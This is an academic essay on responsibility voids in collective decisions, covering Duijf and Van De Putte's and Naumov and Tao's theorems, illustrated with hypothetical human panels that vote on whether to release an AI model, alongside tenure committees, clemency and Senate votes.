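Collectivists can answer that a mistake need not be a fault. Two careful reviewers can study mixed evidence and wrongly conclude that the safeguards work. If their conclusion was reasonable, they have an excuse and the void returns. But the dispute is then about how well the reviewers did their work, which an investigator can examine, rather than how their votes were combined.

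The philosopher Hein Duijf has also studied when such excuses together create a responsibility void. *Responsibility Gaps* lists him, with Braham and van Hees, among those who think such cases are rarer or less troubling than others claim. Duijf distinguishes competitive settings, in which people ask "What should I do?", from cooperative ones, in which they first ask "What should we do?" and then do their part.

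He finds no voids in competitive settings. If the members were entitled to reason as individuals, they lacked the unity that would make the group blameworthy, so there is no group blame to distribute among them. If they should have cooperated, those who didn't are to blame. A collectivist need not accept the first half of this argument. On Pettit's account, a group agent has to answer for its judgments and keep them consistent, and a company with good procedures might do both even if its reviewers were rivals.

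Duijf does find voids in cooperative settings, provided that someone holds a justified but false belief. The belief may be about the group's own members, as when two footballers who cannot talk to each other guess differently about where a pass will go. A prior agreement or a known convention would prevent that kind of void. The release panel doesn't have this problem, since a reviewer can vote no without coordinating with anyone. The relevant beliefs for the panel are about the model. Duijf agrees with the argument from mistaken votes that the members who wrongly passed a criterion are the most blameworthy, unless their error was reasonable.

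Duijf adds that an expert's judgment, unlike a layperson's, is generally justified even when it is wrong. A company that appointed better-qualified reviewers would therefore find it harder to hold any of them responsible, which is an awkward result. He suggests that the prospect of a void may be a reason to require stronger grounds before a belief counts as justified. That seems right for a release that could do serious harm, where a reviewer should need more evidence before declaring that the safeguards work. But no standard of care will prevent every reasonable mistake, so some epistemic voids will remain.

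### Harm that is nobody's fault

Szigeti (2014), in *Are Individualist Accounts of Collective Responsibility Morally Deficient?*, accepts that the members may all be blameless but denies that this leaves a deficit of responsibility. In his view, harm comes either from culpable wrongdoing by individuals, who are then responsible for it, or from something that is nobody's fault. No responsibility is left over for the group in either case.

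Szigeti considers a university tenure committee whose votes follow the same pattern as the release panel's. If the committee votes on each criterion separately, the candidate gets tenure, and a rival can complain that no member wanted this result. If it votes directly on tenure, the candidate is turned down and can complain that, for each requirement, a majority thought she met it. List and Pettit's theorem shows that no procedure can always avoid such conflicts. Szigeti asks what the committee could be guilty of when someone would have had a legitimate complaint whatever it did. We do not usually blame an agent whose options were all equally culpable.

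He still thinks the loser may be owed something. Her career has depended on a choice of procedure unrelated to her merits, much as if the committee had tossed a coin. The university might repeat the process with more members or more criteria, let her apply again a year later, or create a second post. The committee's members may have a duty to help put things right because of their role, even though they did nothing culpable.

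Szigeti also responds to Pettit's worry that people will organise themselves to escape blame. Anyone who deliberately arranged for votes to combine in this way would be individually culpable. This response covers deliberate arrangements, but not a company that benefits from an old procedure whose effects nobody has examined.

The argument fits tenure better than it fits the release of an AI model. In the tenure case, the two candidates have complaints of roughly equal weight. On the release panel, a team whose model is wrongly held back loses time and money, while a dangerous release could kill other people. Each option leaves someone with a complaint, but that does not make the options equally culpable. The victims' complaint is also more serious than the one Szigeti considers, because they object to the injury itself and not only to the influence of the voting procedure.

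Collectivists will add that Szigeti's two sources of harm leave out wrongdoing by the group. His reply depends on the group having had no better option. If the company did have one, he must find an individual who was at fault for not taking it.

### Blame for accepting the procedure

Szigeti does not blame the people who chose the procedure or agreed to work under it, though they are the obvious candidates. Copp had excused them because, in his tenure example, paradoxes of voting were not yet widely known. Szigeti thinks a better defence is that no faultless rule was available.

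Both defences are weak for a release panel set up today. List and Pettit published their theorem in 2002, and a company that designs a safety review can be expected to know that separate votes on each criterion may produce a decision nobody supports. The company also doesn't need a faultless rule, only one whose failures do less harm. For example, it could have required a majority for the release itself as well as for each criterion. The panel would then sometimes refuse a model without an agreed reason, but this is usually less harmful than releasing one that every reviewer thinks is unsafe.

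Braham and van Hees's framework can include these earlier choices, and they point out that the result depends on which decisions we examine. A committee member who voted against the outcome may not be responsible for it if we look only at the final ballot. But if we also consider how the committee came to exist, the member may be responsible, because the vote might not have taken place if they had refused to join.

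Honesty is a good excuse for a reviewer's vote but not for accepting the voting procedure, because a reviewer can object to a voting rule without saying anything false. A reviewer's excuse for accepting the procedure depends on whether they understood what the rule could do and had a reasonable chance to challenge it.

Refusing to serve would satisfy Braham and van Hees's definition, since the reviewer would then not be a cause of the release. But refusing may not help the people at risk, and it could make matters worse if the replacement is less careful. A demand that reviewers press for a better rule is more plausible than a demand that they leave to avoid taking part.

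Pettit replies that people often go along with an organisation's rules reluctantly, for lack of a better option. Here too, that may excuse a junior reviewer who joined the panel last week and had no say in how it votes, but it does not excuse an executive who wrote the rule, knew that it could lead to a model's release against the judgment of every reviewer, and left it in place.

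## The case that it depends on how the criteria are combined

Braham and van Hees hold all three members of the release panel responsible, provided that untruthful votes were eligible. Duijf and Van De Putte accept this proviso and ask whether it rules out responsibility voids on every panel that votes on separate criteria. They prove that whether voids can arise depends on the decision function. Someone is always responsible under the release panel's rule, but under other rules that a company might sensibly adopt, a panel can make a decision even though no member had a reliably better ballot for avoiding it.

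Allowing untruthful votes makes voids harder to find, so any void that remains when every ballot is eligible doesn't depend on a duty to vote honestly.

### When a member counts as responsible

The definition covers panels of *n* ≥ 3 members who answer yes or no to each criterion on a fixed list. A ballot is one member's full set of answers. Each criterion *c* has a threshold *T*(*c*), the number of yes votes it needs to pass, and the decision function *f* turns the panel's findings into one of two or more decisions. On the release panel, *n* is 3, every threshold is 2, and *f* gives "release" only if all three criteria pass.

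Duijf and Van De Putte assume that every ballot is eligible, and that the members know the procedure but nothing about how the others will vote, not even which votes are likely. They also assume that 1 < *T*(*c*) < *n* for every criterion, so no single member can pass or fail a criterion against everyone else.

The definition rests on a comparison between ballots. Write Φ(*O*, *P*) for the panel's decision when one member casts ballot *O* and the others cast ballots *P*. Ballot *O* weakly dominates ballot *O′* for avoiding decision *d* if both of these conditions hold:

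- For every *P*, if Φ(*O′*, *P*) ≠ *d*, then Φ(*O*, *P*) ≠ *d*.
- For at least one *P*, Φ(*O′*, *P*) = *d* but Φ(*O*, *P*) ≠ *d*.

So *O* avoids the decision whenever *O′* does, and in at least one case where *O′* does not. For example, voting no on everything weakly dominates Reviewer A's honest ballot for avoiding release. Voting no blocks the model whenever the honest ballot would, and would also have blocked the model given the votes B and C actually cast.

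A ballot maximally avoids *d* if no other ballot weakly dominates it. A member is responsible for *d* if the panel decides *d* and the member's ballot did not maximally avoid it. A responsibility void occurs when the panel decides *d* even though every member's ballot maximally avoided it. A procedure is immune to voids for *d* if no combination of ballots creates one.

This idea is close to the principle of alternative possibilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities*, the principle is that people are responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise, and it has had broad support throughout the history of philosophy. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, call Duijf and Van De Putte's version "best-effort-based" because it does not require that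 a better ballot would have changed the result. If all three reviewers pass the model on every criterion, none of them could have stopped the release alone. All three are still responsible, because each could have cast a ballot that was sometimes better at preventing the release and never worse.

Some pairs of ballots cannot be ranked, because each prevents release in some situations where the other would not. Failing the model only on capabilities and failing it only on monitoring are one such pair. This doesn't matter on the release panel, because voting no on every criterion prevents release whenever either of those ballots would. Voids arise under rules where no ballot is at least as effective as every other ballot in all situations.

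### Why the release panel is immune

With three reviewers and three criteria, testing one ballot directly against its seven alternatives can take 448 comparisons. Duijf and Van De Putte found a shortcut: looking at how each criterion affects the decision.

A criterion counts towards *d* if, for some findings on the other criteria, changing it from no to yes turns a different decision into *d*. It counts against *d* if changing it from yes to no can do the same. If a criterion counts only towards *d*, no is the safer answer for a member trying to avoid *d*, and if it counts only against *d*, yes is safer. Some criteria count both ways, depending on the other findings, so neither answer is safer for a member who doesn't know how the others will vote. A ballot therefore maximally avoids *d* exactly when it gives the safer answer on every criterion that counts only one way, whatever it answers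 on those that count both ways.

Their main result, Theorem 3, follows from this. Let *A*(*d*) be the set of ballots that maximally avoid *d*, and *F*(*d*) the sets of answers that produce *d* when the decision function is applied to them. The procedure is immune to voids for *d* if and only if the two have nothing in common:

*A*(*d*) ∩ *F*(*d*) = ∅

For one half of the proof, suppose that some ballot belongs to both sets and every member casts it. The panel's findings will match the ballot, so the panel decides *d*, and nobody is responsible. For the other half, suppose that every member casts a ballot in *A*(*d*). They all give the same, right answer on each one-way criterion. Unanimous answers always become the panel's findings, so those findings belong to *A*(*d*) too. If no ballot in *A*(*d*) produces *d*, the panel does not decide *d*.

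Theorem 5 concerns monotonic decision functions, in which no criterion counts both ways. If *f* is monotonic with respect to *d*, the procedure is immune to voids for *d*. This is because a ballot that gives the right answer on every criterion that matters cannot produce *d*. If it did, switching some of those answers to the wrong one could only favour *d* further, so every possible set of findings would produce *d*, which contradicts the assumption that the panel has at least two possible decisions.

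The release panel's rule is monotonic, since passing another criterion never turns a release into a block. The only ballot that maximally avoids release is no on every criterion, and if all the reviewers cast it, the panel blocks the model. The only ballot that maximally avoids blocking is yes on every criterion, and if they all cast that, the panel releases the model. So whichever decision the panel makes, at least one reviewer did not maximally avoid it, and the decision cannot be a responsibility void.

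Theorem 6 shows that a panel with an odd number of members that decides each criterion by simple majority is immune to voids for *d* if and only if, whenever it decides *d*, at least (*n* + 1)/2 members are responsible. Responsibility therefore cannot fall on just one member of an immune panel. If an immune panel decided *d* with fewer than (*n* + 1)/2 members responsible, a majority must have cast ballots in *A*(*d*), and their shared answers would have settled every one-way criterion the right way. The panel's findings would again belong to *A*(*d*), so by Theorem 3 it would not have decided *d*. On the release panel, any release therefore leaves at least two reviewers responsible, and in the case with three different doubts it leaves all three responsible.

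### A unanimous rejection with nobody responsible

Duijf and Van De Putte's counterexample is a committee of three experts advising a government on a farm policy. The experts vote on whether the policy would create inequality among farmers, whether it would produce a food surplus, and whether society needs a surplus. The committee should adopt the policy only if it would create no inequality and would either produce a surplus that society needs or produce no surplus when society doesn't need one.

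A company could use a rule of the same form for AI models, approving a model only if there is no legal obstacle and the safeguards are strict exactly when the model is hazardous. Light safeguards on a hazardous model are dangerous, and strict ones on a harmless model frustrate users for no benefit. Three reviewers vote on each of the three points, and all of them report no legal obstacle, strict safeguards and no hazard. The panel therefore rejects the model, as all three think it should.

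Suppose the rejection was a mistake that harmed people who needed the model. To find out whether a reviewer is responsible, we have to compare that reviewer's ballot with the alternatives. Reporting a legal obstacle could only make rejection more likely, so we only need to compare the four ballots that report none. The table shows the decision each ballot would have led to, given different reports from the other two reviewers, who also see no legal obstacle.

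| Reports of the other two reviewers | Strict, no hazard (actual ballot) | Light, no hazard | Strict, hazard | Light, hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both: strict, no hazard (as happened) | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Strict, hazard / light, hazard | Approve | Reject | Approve | Reject |
| Light, no hazard / light, hazard | Approve | Approve | Reject | Reject |
| Strict, no hazard / light, no hazard | Reject | Approve | Reject | Approve |
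| Strict, hazard / strict, no hazard | Reject | Reject | Approve | Approve |

Every alternative ballot leads to rejection in some row where the actual ballot leads to approval, so no alternative weakly dominates it. Each reviewer therefore maximally avoided the rejection, so none is responsible. The shortcut gives the same result, because only the legal criterion always counts in the same direction. Every ballot that reports no legal obstacle therefore maximally avoids rejection, including ballots whose answers call for rejection.

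The result depends on comparing ballots without counting cases. Braham and van Hees's avoidance potential, which does count them, gives the opposite result. If all 64 combinations of the other reviewers' ballots are possible, the actual ballot scores 30, while reporting strict safeguards and a hazard scores 52, so all three reviewers would be responsible if they could reasonably have cast that ballot. Duijf and Van De Putte's members have no probabilities to work with, so they have no reason to think the larger number of cases is likelier. Real reviewers usually know something about their colleagues, and one who expected the others to read the file the same way would conclude that their own ballot made no difference. Duijf and Van De Putte accept that their test makes most sense when members take every possible vote seriously, and that a different principle may suit panels whose members have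 some idea of how the others will vote.

*Degrees of individual and groupwise backward and forward responsibility in extensive-form games* (2020) also considers the lack of a dominating vote as an excuse. It compares several measures of responsibility in an election with one option that voters ought to avoid and at least two alternatives. One measure gives full responsibility to a single voter who chooses the bad option. Another allows the excuse that, with no single main rival, any other vote might also have helped the bad option win. The stricter measure has a serious drawback, since it also gives every minority full responsibility however its members vote. Under approval voting, where people can vote for as many options as they like, the excuse no longer applies, because voting for everything except the bad option is a dominating ballot.

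The ballot's format also affects who is responsible on the safeguards panel. If the reviewers held the same opinions but voted directly on whether to approve the model, a vote to approve would dominate a vote to reject, and all three would be responsible for the rejection.

Approvals are different from rejections under the safeguards rule. Reporting a legal obstacle is always the best way to avoid approval, and if every reviewer does so, the panel rejects. The procedure is therefore immune to voids for approval, and by Theorem 6 at least two reviewers are responsible whenever the panel approves a model. Duijf and Van De Putte point out that a group may care more about avoiding voids for some decisions than for others, and a company would presumably worry most about approvals. But this protection is limited by the reason it holds reviewers responsible. If the panel approves a dangerous model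 because it wrongly believed the safeguards were strict, the reviewers count as responsible because they did not invent a legal obstacle. A reviewer who correctly reported that the safeguards were light would be responsible for the same reason as the two who were wrong.

### Recognising a vulnerable rule

Theorem 4 lets us check a procedure without first working out which ballots maximally avoid a decision. With three yes-or-no criteria, the eight possible sets of findings are the corners of a cube, and changing one finding moves along an edge. A corner is safe if its findings do not produce *d*. The procedure is immune to voids for *d* if and only if the safe corners have what Duijf and Van De Putte call an affine core. This is a set of safe corners that we get by fixing the findings on some criteria and leaving the others free. From every other safe corner, we must also be able to reach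 some corner in the core by changing only the findings on which the two differ, without producing *d* along the way, whatever order we make the changes in.

Under the safeguards rule, only two corners avoid rejection. Neither has a legal obstacle; one has strict safeguards and a hazard, and the other has light safeguards and no hazard. Moving between them takes two changes, and making either one first leads to rejection because the safeguards no longer match the hazard. With no safe route between the two corners, there is no core, and the procedure is vulnerable. On the release panel, by contrast, the remaining passes in any set of findings that blocks the model can be changed to fails one at a time without ever leading to release, so the corner where everything fails is the core.

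The proof connects this picture to Theorem 3. If a procedure is immune, *A*(*d*) is itself a core, because switching a one-way criterion to its right answer never produces *d*. Conversely, if there is a core, moving any criterion to the core's fixed answer never turns a safe set of findings into *d*. Each criterion that the core fixes therefore either has no effect on *d* or counts only one way, with the fixed answer as the right one. So every ballot in *A*(*d*) must avoid *d*, as the core does.

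Monotonicity is sufficient for immunity but not necessary, as Duijf and Van De Putte show with a rule of the following form. Suppose a company has a panel of reviewers test each model both as a chatbot and as an agent that acts on a user's computer. If the panel finds that the model can use tools, the agent test decides whether to release it; otherwise the chatbot test does. Finding that it can use tools helps a model that passed only the agent test and hurts one that passed only the chatbot test, so the rule is not monotonic. But a reviewer who wants to avoid release can fail the model on both tests, and one who wants to avoid refusal can pass it on both. If all the reviewers failed it on both, or all passed it on both, the panel's answer on tools would not matter.

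### When the panel escalates

Many review procedures have a third option between yes and no. Duijf and Van De Putte describe a hiring committee that invites candidates who meet every criterion, turns down those who meet none, and discusses the rest at a meeting. Conference organisers often sort submissions similarly. A company could likewise have a panel release a model that meets all three criteria, reject one that meets none, and escalate any other case to senior management.

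The panel is immune to responsibility voids for release and rejection, because a reviewer can avoid release by voting no on every criterion and avoid rejection by voting yes on every criterion. No ballot does the same for escalation. Suppose the other two reviewers split on monitoring. If they both pass the model on capabilities and safeguards, a yes on monitoring prevents escalation by completing the set of passes. If they both fail it on capabilities and safeguards, a yes on monitoring causes an escalation that a no would have prevented. A vote on any criterion can work either way, so every ballot maximally avoids escalation, and no reviewer is responsible for it, however they vote. The same is true with any number of criteria, whenever some number of passes is too few for release and too many for rejection.

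Escalating a case usually gives it to someone who can take responsibility, but the void still matters when escalation itself does harm, for example by delaying an urgent security fix or by sending managers so many cases that they stop reading them. The managers may also have excuses if they can choose only among the options the panel leaves them.

To estimate how common such voids are, Duijf and Van De Putte suggest starting with the assumption that all combinations of ballots are equally likely. Three reviewers with three criteria have 512 combinations. The safeguards rule produces a void in 32 of them (about 6%). The three-way rule produces a void in 384 (75%), because every escalation is a void. Reviewers who read the same evidence tend to agree, so real frequencies would differ. But if a design escalates most cases, no one on the panel would be responsible, in this sense, for most of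 its decisions.

### Endorsement and avoidability

All the reviewers on the release panel are responsible for a decision that none of them supports, while no one on the safeguards panel is responsible for its unanimous rejection, which every member supports. Both results follow from the same definition, which doesn't take the members' beliefs into account.

Another hypothetical case shows that both features can be missing at once. Suppose a company approves a deployment only if exactly one party can shut the system down, since several parties might give conflicting orders. Three reviewers vote separately on whether the developer, the customer and the hosting company have this power. Each reviewer names a different party, so all three would approve the deployment. But each party gets only one vote out of three, so the panel finds that nobody can shut the system down and rejects the deployment.

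| Case | Reviewers who support the decision | Reviewers responsible under the definition |
|---|---|---|
| Release panel with three different doubts | None | All |
| Release panel where everyone passes everything | All | All |
| Unanimous rejection under the safeguards rule | All | None |
| Rejection under the shutdown rule | None | None |

Whether members endorse a decision is therefore no guide to whether they had a better way of avoiding it. The definition may be wrong, because if three people study a model, agree that the company should reject it and answer accordingly, they seem like the most obvious people to hold responsible. *Experimental Assessment of Aggregation Principles in Argumentation-enabled Collective Intelligence* (2016) reports an argument by David Rönnegard that we may hold every member of a committee responsible when it decides by unanimous vote, though not necessarily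 otherwise. If the rule requires unanimity, avoidability supports the same conclusion, because each member could have stopped the decision. The safeguards panel's members agreed but had no such veto, so only their agreement could make them responsible.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known reason to think this could be enough. In his example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* recounts it, Black wants Jones to do something and would make him do it if Jones hesitated. Jones does it for his own reasons, and Black never steps in. Jones could not have done otherwise, but he still seems responsible. Critics reply that Black cannot be sure what Jones will do unless Jones's choice was already determined, and some philosophers deny that people are responsible for determined choices. If the choice was not determined, Jones may have had an alternative.

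Even if Frankfurt is right, his example doesn't settle the panel's case. Jones performs the action himself, whereas the reviewers only answer three questions. A colleague outside the panel might also have welcomed the rejection without being responsible for it. So endorsement isn't enough for responsibility, and the reviewers must also have contributed to the decision to be responsible for it. They did, since any two of their ballots guaranteed it.

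*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) discusses a test based on what people brought about. In many US states, a prisoner on death row receives clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. Suppose both refuse, and DNA evidence later shows that the prisoner was innocent. Neither could have saved the prisoner alone, but each refusal guaranteed the execution, so we can say that each party saw to it. This test would not hold anyone on the safeguards panel responsible, because a single reviewer's ballot does not guarantee the outcome. Duijf and Van De Putte's comparison would make both parties responsible in the clemency case, since supporting clemency could only have helped the prisoner.

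The philosopher Christopher Kutz looks at people's intentions instead. His main example, also described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is the Allied bombing of Dresden, in which so many aircraft took part that no single pilot's bombs made a difference. Kutz argues that we should judge the pilots by the overlapping intentions that led them to participate. On this view, the reviewers who rejected the model could be accountable for what they did together, even though none of them had a better ballot to cast. The members of the release panel also took part in a joint review, so they might be accountable even though they opposed the result, but taking part in a procedure doesn't mean endorsing its outcome.

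It seems better to treat endorsement and avoidability as separate tests than to choose between them. The encyclopedia reports a relevant distinction by the philosopher Gary Watson, between whether an action reflects a person's values and judgments and whether it would be fair to demand something else of them. The unanimous rejection reflects the reviewers' judgment. But if we blame them for how they voted, we should be able to name a ballot they ought to have cast, and without knowing the others' votes they had no reliably better one. On the release panel there was a better ballot, but casting it meant lying. In a later book, Duijf (2022) similarly models several conceptions of responsibility instead of defending a single definition.

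On this reading, the unanimous rejection is a weak example of a void, because the reviewers can reasonably answer for a decision they all wanted. The shutdown case is a much stronger example, because the reviewers opposed the decision and no ballot weakly dominated the ones they cast. Counting cases doesn't make them responsible either, since their honest ballots already had the highest avoidance potential available, 44 out of 64. An investigator could still ask why at least two of them were wrong about who controlled the system, and why the company never had them vote on the approval itself.

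### Panels where one objection blocks

Many safety reviews let a single objection block a release. The theorems do not cover these reviews, because Duijf and Van De Putte exclude thresholds of *n*, where one no vote makes a criterion fail. They also exclude thresholds of 1, where a single yes is enough.

Duijf and Van De Putte show why the exclusion matters with a panel that votes on two criteria, each of which passes if at least one member says yes. The panel approves if both criteria pass or both fail. Passing one criterion can therefore help or hurt approval, depending on the other, and the shortcut would wrongly imply that every ballot maximally avoids rejection and that voids are possible. Any one member can guarantee approval by voting yes on both criteria. If the panel rejects, anyone who voted differently is responsible, so there is no void. Duijf and Van De Putte leave open which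 conditions rule out voids on such panels in general.

We can apply the definition directly to simple rules. Suppose the panel released a model only if all three reviewers passed it on every criterion. The model that A, B and C reviewed would then have failed on all three criteria. If the panel released a model, every reviewer must have voted yes on every criterion. Any of them could have prevented the release with a single no, so all of them would be responsible. If the panel blocked a model, anyone who had voted no on any criterion would be responsible, because voting yes throughout is the best way to avoid blocking. A reviewer who voted no because of an honest doubt would thus be responsible for the refusal, which is what a company wants from someone it has given a veto.

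## The case that someone must have had the power to prevent the outcome

Several computer scientists who study multi-agent systems, in which people or programs make decisions together, use a definition under which someone is responsible for an outcome only if, at some point before it happened, they had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever everyone else did. For example, a reviewer with a veto can stop a release whatever the other reviewers do.

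This is a stricter reading of "could have done otherwise" than Duijf and Van De Putte's, which requires only that a member had a reliably better ballot. The two readings exist because, as Jiang and Naumov (2025) explain in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, a single member of a panel that votes on several criteria can almost never guarantee that the panel avoids a given decision. Philosophers who study such panels therefore look for the most effective action available instead. The stricter reading suits procedures in which people act in turn and can see what others have done.

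### Finding the points where someone had the power

Naumov and Tao represent a procedure as a tree. Each branching point is a moment when one or more members choose, and each path ends in a decision. To find where a member *i* could have prevented decision *d*, we can work backwards from the ends and build up a set of points, *W*ᵢ:

- An end belongs to *W*ᵢ if the decision there is not *d*.
- An earlier point belongs to *W*ᵢ if *i* can act so that the next point is in *W*ᵢ, whatever the others choose.

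If the panel decides *d*, member *i* is responsible exactly when the path to *d* passed through *W*ᵢ.

One of Naumov and Tao's examples is the two-person rule for launching a nuclear missile, under which two officers must both turn their keys. If the missile launches, both officers are responsible, because either could have prevented it by not turning their key. If it doesn't launch, nobody is responsible, because neither officer could have forced a launch. *Responsible Mechanism Design* (Naumov, 2026) adds the president, who alone can authorise the launch, so three people are responsible if the missile launches.

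A panel has the same structure if a single no is enough to fail a criterion. Under both the strict test and Duijf and Van De Putte's definition, all the reviewers are responsible for a release. But under the strict test, a reviewer whose no led to a refusal is not responsible for it, because a yes from that reviewer would not have guaranteed the release.

Another tree describes the US Senate, where the vice president votes only to break a tie. Suppose all 100 senators vote at the same time. If they tie, the vice president can pass or reject the bill and is responsible for whichever happens. If the bill passes by 60 votes to 40, nobody is responsible, because no senator could have guaranteed its defeat. The same is true at 51 to 49, because a senator who switched sides would only have produced a tie, and the vice president might still have passed the bill.

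Naumov and Tao also consider a dean who may settle a matter alone or delegate it to a committee. If the dean delegates and no committee member can settle the vote alone, no member is responsible for the result under the strict test. The dean is responsible, even without voting, because the dean could have decided the other way at the start.

### Why a procedure without gaps needs an elected dictator

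Naumov and Tao call a procedure an elected dictatorship if every path through it includes a point at which some member can force either result. The dean has this power from the start. In other elected dictatorships, earlier choices determine who gets it, which is why Naumov and Tao call the dictator "elected". The Senate procedure gives the power to the vice president after a tie but to nobody otherwise, so it is not an elected dictatorship.

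Their main theorem covers decision procedures with two possible results in which everyone can see all the earlier moves. Such a procedure always leaves at least one member responsible for the result if and only if it is an elected dictatorship. One direction is easy to prove, because a member who could force either result could have prevented whichever one occurred.

For the other direction, two different members cannot have opposite powers at the same point. If one could force a yes and the other a no, both could use their power, and the result would have to be both yes and no. So if yes and no can each be forced at the same point, a single member has both powers.

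Suppose the procedure reaches a point where one member can force a no, but nobody can force a yes or could have done so earlier. That member can make a move that keeps the power to force a no. Because the member cannot also force a yes, the others have some reply after which the member still cannot force one. Nobody else can force a yes, since the member can force a no. Repeating these moves leads to a no that nobody ever had the power to prevent, which is a gap. The same argument works with yes and no exchanged.

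In a procedure without gaps, then, the first person to gain power over the result must gain power over both results. Someone must gain power before the end, because otherwise the last choice would settle a result that nobody could have prevented, so every path includes an elected dictator.

The theorem covers decisions with two possible results and can fail when there are three. Suppose one reviewer can either escalate a case or pass it to a colleague, who then releases or rejects the model. Whichever of the three results occurs, someone could have prevented it, but neither reviewer has the power to force any result they choose.

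Responsibility also depends on what people know. In 2017, after a tied vote, two candidates for a seat on Northumberland County Council in England drew straws. In Naumov's version, one candidate holds a short and a long straw, and the other pulls one. If the second candidate pulls the short straw, it would be odd to hold that candidate responsible for losing, because they could have pulled the long one but had no way of knowing which it was. The definition therefore has to require that people know which strategy would work. Under that requirement, drawing straws leaves a responsibility gap, even though the second candidate can, in a sense, produce either result.

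For procedures with hidden information, Naumov and Tao prove that every procedure they call an "epistemic" elected dictatorship is free of gaps, and that every gap-free procedure is what they call a "semi-epistemic" elected dictatorship. They also prove that some gap-free procedures are not epistemic elected dictatorships and that some semi-epistemic ones have gaps.

### The release panel when reviewers vote in turn

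If the release panel's three reviewers vote at the same time, nobody is responsible for the release. Even if A had voted no on everything, B and C could have passed all three criteria, and the same is true of each of the other reviewers.

The same holds for every panel that Duijf and Van De Putte's theorems cover, if the members vote simultaneously. Whatever one member of such a panel does, the others can together produce any set of findings, so no member can guarantee that the panel avoids a given decision. Under the strict test, every decision by such a panel is therefore a responsibility void, even on panels that Duijf and Van De Putte prove immune to voids.

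Suppose instead that the reviewers hand in their full ballots openly, in the order A, B, C, and vote honestly.

1. A cannot guarantee a refusal, because B and C can still pass everything. A votes no on capabilities and yes on the other two criteria.
2. B can now block the model by also voting no on capabilities, since two no votes fail a criterion. B votes no on safeguards only.
3. Monitoring has already passed, but capabilities and safeguards each have one yes and one no. C can block the model by failing either of them. C votes no on monitoring only, and the panel releases the model.

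B and C are therefore responsible, and A is not. If A and B had instead approved everything, all three criteria would have passed before C voted, and nobody would be responsible. Neither A nor B could have guaranteed a refusal, because C might have supplied the second yes on each criterion. This case also illustrates the theorem's proof, because once A has approved everything, B can force a release but not a refusal.

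The table shows who endorses each decision, who is responsible under the avoidability test if everyone votes at once, and who is responsible under the strict test.

| Votes and result | Endorsement | Avoidability | Power to prevent, simultaneous votes | Power to prevent, open votes in the order A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each reviewer doubts a different criterion; release | None | A, B and C | None | B and C |
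| All three pass everything; release | A, B and C | A, B and C | None | None |
| A and B pass everything, C fails everything; release | A and B | A and B | None | None |
| All three fail the safeguards only; refusal | A, B and C | A, B and C | None | None |

In these cases, under the strict test, someone is responsible only for the release that nobody supports. The test also does not settle the dispute about honest voting. B could have blocked the model only by voting that its capabilities were too high, when B sincerely thought they were low enough. C would also have had to misreport a belief. If untruthful votes are not eligible, neither of them had a usable power to prevent the release.

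Order matters even more if the reviewers vote aloud on one criterion at a time. If the reviewer with the doubt always speaks first, each colleague has a chance to join in and fail the criterion, so all three reviewers are responsible for the release. If the doubter always speaks last, the other two have already passed the criterion, and nobody is responsible, even though the votes are the same. This difference makes some sense, because people who have heard a doubt can act on it, but it also lets a chair who sets the speaking order choose whether anyone will be responsible.

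### Responsibility for the absence of a responsible person

Shi (2023), in *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games*, asks whether someone can be responsible for the gap itself. Her main example is a petition for clemency for Barry Beach, whom a Montana court had sentenced in 1984 to 100 years in prison for murder. Doubts about the case had grown since. The governor supported clemency but could grant it only if the state's parole board recommended it, and the board had made clear that it would refuse. In December 2014, a legislator introduced a bill to let the governor decide without the board.

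If the legislature had rejected the bill and the board had refused, nobody would have been responsible under the strict test for keeping Beach in prison. The governor would have had no choice to make. The legislature and the board could each have passed the decision to the governor, but neither could have guaranteed what the governor would do.

But either of them could have guaranteed that the governor would be responsible for the result. Each would therefore have been responsible for the gap, and Shi calls this kind of responsibility higher-order responsibility. The state's House of Representatives did approve the bill in January 2015, and the governor granted clemency that November.

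There can also be gaps in responsibility for gaps. Shi proves that if we keep asking who could have prevented the previous gap, we eventually find someone, provided that the harm was avoidable. Jiang and Naumov show that when *n* people each act once, in a fixed sequence, and see all the earlier choices, *n* orders of responsibility are always enough to find someone.

The argument starts from a set of choices that would have avoided the harm. If only the last person departed from these choices, that person could have prevented the harm. If the last two people departed from them, the earlier of the two could have stuck to the safe choice. The harm would then have occurred only if the last person chose it, and that person would have been responsible. So someone is responsible either for the harm or for the gap, meaning that harm occurred with no one responsible for it. Each step further back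 adds at most one more order of responsibility.

On the release panel, two orders of responsibility are enough. If A and B approve everything in open voting, nobody is responsible for the release, but both are responsible for the gap. If either had failed a single criterion, a later reviewer would have been responsible for any release, because that reviewer could have joined the objection. C could not have prevented the gap.

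This makes sense for managers who leave a job unassigned. It is less convincing for reviewers who sincerely found nothing wrong, because they could have avoided the gap only by reporting a doubt they didn't have. Being responsible for a gap is also different from being responsible for the harm. A legislature that keeps a bad clemency procedure has failed to make someone answerable, but it hasn't decided that a particular prisoner should stay in prison.

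Checking a procedure for gaps can be difficult. In their work on gaps and diffusion, Jiang and Naumov describe a procedure with a logical formula, since a full table of results can grow exponentially with the number of people. They prove that deciding whether the procedure is gap-free is Π₃-complete, so it is as hard as any question of the form "for every *x*, is there a *y* such that, for every *z*, some condition holds?" If we also count responsibility for gaps, up to order *d*, the problem is Π₂d₊₁-complete, so each extra order adds another "is there" and another "for every" to the question.

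No fast general method is known for such problems. A computer can immediately check every possible ballot from three reviewers with three criteria, but the lack of a fast method could matter for large systems of automated agents. Shi shows that if the whole tree has already been written out, the time needed to check it for a given kind of responsibility grows only in proportion to the tree's size.

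### When removing a gap leaves several people responsible

Jiang and Naumov give the example of a salsa team of Ann, Bob and Charles. The rules require a woman and a man in costumes of the same colour, and each dancer has a red, a white and a blue costume. If they choose without consulting each other and all pick different colours, the organisers disqualify the team, and nobody is responsible because nobody could have guaranteed a match. Making people act in turn can close a gap like this but leave several of them responsible at once, which Jiang and Naumov call diffusion of responsibility.

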